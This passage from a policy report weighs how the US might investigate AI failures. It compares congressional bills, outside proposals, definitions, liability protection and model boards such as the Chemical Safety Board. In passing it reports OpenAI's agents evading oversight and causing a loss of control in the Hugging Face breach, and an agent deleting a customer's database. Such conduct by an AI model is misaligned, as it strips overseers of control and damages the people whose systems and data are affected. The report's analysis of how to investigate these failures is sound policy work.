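Some Republicans support new legislation. Moran co-chairs the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which started in the House on November 19 with 26 members, seven of them Republicans (Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*). In September, Semafor reported that Senators Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, and Ted Cruz and John Thune, both Republicans, were discussing an AI safety bill (LaCasse, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*). Thune leads the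 Senate's Republicans, so his involvement could matter more than the number of sponsors on a House bill.

Most bills need 60 votes to advance in the Senate, and then the president's signature. Smalley describes the White House as steadfastly opposed to regulating AI, though in the summer it restricted the release of some models because of security concerns. A bill that requires reporting to the Commerce Department may therefore be more likely to pass than one that creates an independent board that could criticize the administration. The November proposal might do better than Markey's because members of both parties support it, but its supporters would still need to persuade the president to accept a successor to a board whose members his administration dismissed.

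### Which of the earlier cases each bill would cover

The table shows how five of the bills would apply to the cases from the earlier sections. The quoted words in Warner's row come from the bill, and the other rows are based on published descriptions.

| Bill and what limits it | Ford crashes | Epic Sepsis Model | Character.AI and Sewell Setzer | Apple Card | Hugging Face breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
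| Markey: agents' hacks of federal systems or critical infrastructure; weaknesses in the AI supply chain | Out: no hack | Out: no hack | Out: no hack | Out: no hack | Arguable under "critical infrastructure"; probably in under "supply chain" |
| Moran: designated advanced models; listed dangers such as evading human oversight | Out: not an advanced enough model | Out: not an advanced enough model | Out: a user's death is not a listed danger | Out: not an advanced enough model | Probably in: agents evaded oversight |
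| Kill Switch: large AI companies and costly models; 10 deaths, $100 million in damage or loss of control | Out: three deaths | Out: far too little computing power | Out: one death and no loss of control | Out: no harm on that scale | In: loss of control |
| Warner: an "event" that raises the risk to "human life, health, property, or the environment" | Probably in: "human life" | Arguable: "health," but perhaps no single "event" | Arguable: "human life," if the chatbot raised the risk | Probably out: no danger to life, health or property | Probably in: "property," if it includes private data and code |
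| FRONTIER: large frontier developers | Out: Ford is not one | Out: Epic is not one | Probably out: a small developer | Out: Goldman Sachs is not one | OpenAI is covered, but the audit is not about the breach |

Hospitals and banks belong to critical infrastructure sectors, so Markey's board could investigate if an AI agent hacked one. It could not investigate a hospital's own software for failing to warn of sepsis, because that failure would not involve a hack. This would be true even if the failure harmed more patients than the hack did.

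The result for the Kill Switch Act could change if investigators counted deaths together. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, probably meets the bill's size limits, unlike Character.AI, and several families have sued it over deaths. If 10 people died after similar conversations with one model, a lawyer could argue that the model's conduct led to all 10 deaths. OpenAI would answer that the conversations were separate and the deaths had separate causes. Someone would have to investigate the deaths to settle that dispute, so a trigger that requires proof that the model led to 10 deaths would come too late to start the investigation.

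Warner's word "event" is also hard to apply to repeated failures. A crash has a time and a place, but the Epic Sepsis Model missed cases routinely. The Michigan researchers could perhaps have treated the event as a hospital's decision to switch the model on, or as the day they discovered how poorly it performed. Adding "or pattern of events" would avoid the argument over what counts as the event.

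The Apple Card complaints fit none of the five. A low credit limit can be unfair without putting anyone's life or property in danger, and the lending model was neither an agent nor among the most advanced systems.

The November board would cover incidents similar to those covered by Markey's if its law required a cyber incident before the board could investigate, and similar to those covered by Warner's if its law adopted a general definition of an AI safety incident. A board with Warner's definition and Markey's subpoena power could plausibly investigate four of the five cases. It would add the least to the investigation of the Ford crashes, which the NTSB could already investigate, and the most to the investigations of the sepsis model and the death of Sewell Setzer.

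## Whether one body should do it: designs, objections and alternatives

Researchers and policy groups outside Congress have been designing investigators for AI failures since at least 2024. Most of the designs borrow from the NTSB, but they differ on whether an investigator who receives a report should judge how serious the incident is, secure the evidence, stop the harm, or meet with the company.

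### What each design would do first

*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, from Georgetown's CSET, proposes a system in which companies must report some incidents and can volunteer others, and members of the public can also send in reports. An independent board would then look for the root cause of any "significant" incident. The board would first have to decide which incidents are significant, a definition CSET leaves for later. CSET also suggests exploring something like a flight recorder for AI, which could save a "snapshot" of a model's technical data during an incident.

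CSET's case for mandatory reporting draws on evidence from hospitals. New York's mandatory system recorded 11,028 adverse events between 1998 and 2003, while the Joint Commission's voluntary system received 176 reports from the state over a similar period. The two systems defined events slightly differently, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

In September 2026, after the Hugging Face breach, Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI proposed a federal body that could compel documents and testimony and work with outside experts such as METR, Common Dreams reported. The body would first check whether the event met a clear legal trigger, and its inquiry would be limited to that incident. The law would protect some confidential information and give one agency priority, so that a developer would not face several investigations of the same facts.

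*A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (Ortega, 2025) puts containment before investigation and covers only threats to national security. Ortega works at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behavior. Before releasing an advanced model, a developer would write a "national security case," a structured argument that the model does not pose an unacceptable risk of, say, a major cyberattack. Any later event that weakened a claim in this document would count as an incident. The developer would have to report it within 24 hours, and a government agency would coordinate any emergency response. The agency could then study the cause and order all relevant developers to change their procedures.

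Ortega illustrates this with an invented case in which an attacker uses a model to write deceptive emails to employees of an electricity grid. The developer reports the attack after six hours, and the agency warns the grid. Twenty days after the report, investigators start looking for the cause. They obtain the attacker's exchanges with the model and vary the inputs to find out which part got past its safeguards. Developers must then test their models for the same weakness.

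This plan would combine investigation and regulation in one agency, though Congress separated them in aviation. It also covers only models that a company has released to the public, so it would have missed most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack. Ortega acknowledges that developers could also reduce their reporting duties by making fewer claims in the national security case. The agency could prevent this by reviewing the document before release.

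The Aspen Policy Academy, a policy training program, wrote a procedure for investigating AI incidents for Utah's AI office, which runs the Doctronic prescribing pilot. Officials, developers and industry experts would look for an incident's root cause together, according to StateScoop's *Should states treat AI incidents like aviation accidents, and investigate?*. Companies in the state's program would sign a pledge to publish the findings, which Doctronic's agreement does not require. However, the AI office would still be examining its own pilot.

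| Proposal | First step after a report | Evidence it could demand | Power to order changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSET | Decide whether the incident is significant | Data from recorders that developers would have to build in | None; it would recommend rules |
| Arnold and Llerena | Check the legal trigger | Documents and testimony | None proposed |
| Ortega | Contain the threat | Logs, documents and access to the model | Yes, over all relevant developers |
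| Aspen Policy Academy | Bring officials, the developer and experts together | Whatever the company's agreement with Utah allows | Utah can end the company's pilot |

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) compares reporting systems in nine American industries but does not propose a new body. It identifies seven design choices, one of which, the system's purpose, affects most of the others. A system designed for learning needs people to admit mistakes, but one designed for accountability may punish them for doing so. Wei and Heim found that few systems achieve both learning and accountability, which is a good argument for keeping an investigator separate from any office that can fine companies.

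They also recommend collecting near misses. A board that heard only about deaths would miss most of the warnings. In one hospital study they cite, 82 percent of reported safety incidents harmed nobody, and fewer than 1 percent caused major harm.

### Expertise in AI or in the sector

A specialist AI board might know too little about the settings where AI fails. It took medical knowledge to see why the Epic Sepsis Model's warnings could come too late. In the BlueCruise investigation, the NTSB's most revealing test examined where a driver could hold a phone without the camera detecting it. Corrigan, Daniels and colleagues defended the existing agencies partly for this reason.

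That is a strong reason to leave car crashes with the NTSB, but a weaker one when companies in several sectors use the same model. If a model gave dangerous answers through a toy, a bank's website and a pharmacy app, three agencies could each examine one product without anyone testing the model itself. A board also would not need to employ every kind of expert. The NTSB borrows engineers from the companies involved, and Finland's investigators hire specialists for particular cases.

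A board made up only of AI engineers would have a different weakness. It would lack people who study how organizations make decisions, and it would need them to find out why OpenAI's staff let the test continue in June. Singh (2026), in *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them*, argues that describing OpenAI's agents as "going rogue" treats their autonomy as the cause of the breach and obscures the company's responsibility for the conditions that made it possible.

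### What counts as an AI incident

As of July 2025, according to Wei and Heim, there was no definition of an AI incident that most experts accepted. Vague or narrow definitions let companies avoid reporting incidents. For example, some state data breach laws exempted encrypted data, so companies did not report thefts in which hackers had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, consumers' complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1 percent.

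The same problem has already arisen with AI. California officials said the Hugging Face breach did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the AI governance research group GovAI. The brief recommends extending the reporting duty to near misses and to models that a company is still training, testing or using internally.

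Ortega points out that a broad definition can fail too. The definition used by the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, includes events that "could plausibly lead to" serious harm. An engineer on call at night may not know whether a strange request to a model could plausibly lead to the failure of a water plant.

A law can partly avoid this problem by using one definition for reporting and another for investigating. Companies need a precise list of what to report, because they may be fined for leaving something out. An investigator can have much wider discretion, because the main harm from opening the wrong case is wasted work. The NTSB already works this way. Its rules list specific events that aircraft operators must report, such as a fire in flight, while its statute lets it choose to investigate other transportation accidents that involve a recurring problem.

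The limits of an investigator's remit still matter if a company challenges them in court. The US Chemical Safety Board, a small federal agency that investigates industrial chemical accidents, looked into the 2010 explosion on the Deepwater Horizon oil rig. The rig's owner, Transocean, resisted its subpoenas, arguing that the accident was outside the board's remit. An appeals court ruled for the board in September 2014, more than four years after the explosion. An AI company could cause a similar delay by arguing that a failure was due to ordinary software or human error. The law should let a board investigate whenever AI may have contributed, because the board often cannot know whether it did until it has the records.

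### Overlapping inquiries

OpenAI could reasonably complain that enough authorities already investigate it, including Alabama, California and the European Commission. Computer security has similar duplication. Wei and Heim cite a count of at least 45 federal requirements to report cyber incidents, spread across 22 agencies and sometimes covering the same events.

But Alabama and California are mainly concerned with whether OpenAI broke their laws. METR studied the agents' behavior in detail but had no power to demand evidence. A new board would repeat some requests for documents, but it would not duplicate anyone's conclusions.

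The priority that Arnold and Llerena propose would reduce the burden further if the lead agency collected the evidence once and shared the factual record. Congress would have to decide whether this priority also applied to the states. The NTSB's priority covers only other federal agencies, so a similar rule would not have delayed California's lawsuit. That seems right, because a state should not have to wait two years for a federal report before trying to stop a dangerous practice.

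### Candor and lawsuits

A frank account of a failure helps plaintiffs' lawyers as well as investigators. Wei and Heim list fear of liability among the most common reasons people give for not reporting incidents. In one survey they cite, 72 percent of physicians said they would be more likely to report if the law kept their reports out of litigation. Companies may also keep fewer records if they expect a court to see them, which would hurt a later safety investigation more than failing to report would.

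Aviation has the best-known remedy. Since 1975, pilots, air traffic controllers and others have sent more than two million confidential reports to a system run by NASA. NASA does not regulate airlines, and the FAA, which does, cannot use the reports to punish anyone, with some exceptions. NASA also runs a version for railroads, which has been much less successful. Only 23 of about 800 companies joined, and some later left.

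AI companies may behave more like the railroads. Wei and Heim note that developers compete intensely and have been reluctant to share technical information. They also note that unions help run some of aviation's other reporting programs, and AI workers have almost no unions. A voluntary system would probably attract the more careful companies first, which is one reason to make reports of serious incidents compulsory and offer protection only for what people add to the required report.

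GovAI proposes pilot programs with a "safe harbor," a limited promise of legal protection for companies that report early and candidly. The promise would need firm limits, because a broad safe harbor could deprive families like Megan Garcia's of evidence they rely on in court. A reasonable compromise would protect interviews and analysis made for the safety investigation, but keep chat logs, test results and emails that predate it available to the courts.

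### Models that investigators cannot rerun

An investigator can keep a broken engine part for years, but a company may alter or retire an AI model within months, a problem METR encountered at OpenAI. Ortega wrote in 2025 that even if investigators had the right model, tools for examining its inner workings could not reliably explain why it had given a particular answer.

A safety investigation does not have to prove a cause beyond doubt, so this objection is not decisive. The NTSB looks for a probable cause, and investigators can often establish one by experiment. Suppose a chatbot gives a harmful reply in 60 of 200 reruns of the same conversation, but in only 4 of 200 after investigators remove one of the company's hidden instructions. They could not describe every step inside the model, but they would have good evidence that the instruction contributed to the harm.

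CSET's snapshot could preserve what such an experiment requires. GovAI recommends that the law specify which data developers must keep and require more reliable ways to trace an agent's actions to its source. Such tracing would have helped Hugging Face identify the intruder sooner.

Some causes will remain unknown, as with Microsoft's stolen key. Other important causes lie outside the model. For example, investigators don't need to rerun an agent to find out who let OpenAI's tests resume on July 7.

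### Independence from the White House

The Commerce Department's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) would be the obvious choice if the government wanted an office that already tests AI models to investigate failures too, but its history in 2026 is a reason not to combine the two jobs.

The director the center hired in April was gone within days. The replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The head of the center's parent institute has been acting director since then. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported in November that the center had stopped publishing its research and that in August members of Congress had begun asking why. Two former officials said the staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House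 office.

The White House's involvement apparently began earlier. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relays a story by The Information, says that about six months before October, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited two White House officials to help manage the center: Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Three senior staff were due to move to the White House and report to them.

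Critics fear that officials could alter or soften the center's findings to please the technology industry. Published evidence does not show that this has happened, or that the White House caused the center to stop publishing. Supporters of the new arrangement argue that it could bring the center more attention and money. This is a serious argument because the center's main job is to advise the government and its budget is small. ABC News put the budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

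It is a poor argument for an investigator, which may have to explain why the government ignored a warning. A separate board with its own statute would be more secure, although a president could probably still dismiss its members. Congress could protect the board's work by letting it open cases without permission, setting a deadline for each report, and requiring it to put the factual record in a public docket, so that new members could not easily remove the evidence even if they reached different conclusions.

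### How the Chemical Safety Board has fared

The Chemical Safety Board is a better guide than the NTSB to what a small AI board might become. Congress modeled it on the NTSB, with five members and no power to regulate. It was created in 1990 but did not begin work until 1998. In recent years it has had roughly 50 employees or fewer and a budget of about $14 million.

The Chemical Safety Board's best investigations show what a small agency can add. In 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 people. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) fined BP about $21 million for safety violations. The board's 2007 report traced the accident further back, to cost cutting and weak oversight by BP's management. The board also criticized OSHA for inspecting refineries too little, a finding OSHA was unlikely to reach in its own enforcement case.

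The board's recommendations have had mixed results. In 2006, after counting 281 dust fires and explosions over 25 years, it asked OSHA for a general standard to prevent combustible dust explosions, but OSHA has never issued one.

The agency has also struggled with its workload. The law requires it to report on the cause of any accidental chemical release that kills or seriously injures someone or causes substantial property damage, but it has never had the staff to investigate more than a small share of these. It issued a rule requiring companies to report accidents only in 2020, after a federal court ordered it to. From May 2020 it had only one member for more than a year and a half. It had a backlog of 17 investigations in 2022, which it cleared by the end of 2023 under new leadership.

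The Chemical Safety Board's existence has rarely been secure. President Trump's first administration repeatedly proposed eliminating it, but Congress kept funding it. His second administration proposed closing it by the end of September 2026, arguing that it duplicates the work of OSHA and the Environmental Protection Agency. The Texas City case is good evidence against that argument.

The dispute continued as new accidents happened. On May 26, a storage tank in Longview, Washington, failed and killed 11 people, according to *Trump Moved to Eliminate Chemical Safety Board Before Deadly Spill Killed 11* (Ludwig, 2026). In June, the board was still investigating chemical disasters in West Virginia, according to *Trump administration wants to close the watchdog investigating West Virginia's chemical disasters* (Maui News). The threat of closure will make it hard for the board to keep experienced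 investigators, though it did not cause the tank to fail.

An AI board of this size would also have to budget for computing. OpenAI gave METR free use of models for one narrow inquiry, and that use was worth nearly 3 percent of the Chemical Safety Board's annual budget. A public investigator should pay for its own computing, or it will depend on the companies it investigates.

### Three alternatives and their costs

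The quickest response to a major incident is a one-off inquiry. In *AI Policy Leaders Urge Trump Administration to Investigate OpenAI Security Incident*, MacKenzie describes a coalition's letter asking the administration to investigate the Hugging Face breach with help from independent auditors. Such an inquiry would need no new agency, but someone would have to choose the investigators and negotiate access while the evidence was disappearing. The administration could also decline to investigate, or end the inquiry early.

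Congress has three main options for a more permanent arrangement. It could widen the remits of existing agencies, set up an office that refers each orphan case (one that no agency has taken) to a lead agency, or create a small board that investigates those cases itself. The staff numbers below are rough estimates.

| | Wider remits | Referral office | Small permanent board |
|---|---|---|---|
| New law | Amendments to several statutes, including a duty to publish causes | A short statute that lets the office require an agency to take a case | A full statute with subpoenas, preservation of evidence and protection for witnesses |
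| Staff | A few AI specialists at each agency | 10 to 20 people | About 50 people, plus computing |
| Time to set up | Short where powers exist; years where Congress must act | Months after Congress acts | Probably years |
| Delay in each case | Depends on the agency's other work | Days or weeks to choose a lead agency, then that agency's own delays | Short at first, but a backlog could form |
| Main gap that remains | Failures that belong to no sector | Cases in which no agency has the necessary powers | Cases the board is too small to take |

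Giving existing agencies wider remits would work best for cars and hospitals. NHTSA needs no new law to require the automation data that the NTSB has requested since 2017. Congress could require the FDA to investigate patterns of missed diagnoses, including those involving software that is not a medical device. For chatbots, Congress could define software as a consumer product, which would let the CPSC act without first settling whether an app is an "article." But the agencies would then compete for the same few AI specialists. Wei and Heim also warn that regulators may avoid looking for incidents that reflect badly on them.

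A referral office would be the cheapest of the three. In Britain, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience has proposed that central government collect incident reports, coordinate the response to major incidents and then look for lessons across sectors. An American version could have assigned Sewell Setzer's death to the FTC or the CPSC within days and required a public answer. But the office could not give either agency new powers. It might have been able to refer the Hugging Face breach only to the FBI, which looks for crimes, and CISA, which cannot compel a developer to explain how it trained its model.

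The permanent board is the only one of the three that could investigate such a breach from start to finish. Both boards that members of Congress have proposed are permanent, although Markey's would deal mainly with hacks. A permanent board would also be the hardest to create and, judging by the Chemical Safety Board, the easiest to deprive of resources. To keep its workload manageable, Congress should let it choose its cases but require it to explain publicly why it declined a serious one.

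Congress could start with the referral office and later make it the board's intake desk. The deletion of Jason Lemkin's database was probably too small for a board to investigate, but an office that received similar complaints from ten other customers could recognize a pattern. After a year, its list of cases that no agency could take would help Congress judge how large the board needs to be. Lawmakers might treat the office as sufficient and never create the board, so the statute creating the office should also set a date for the board to open.
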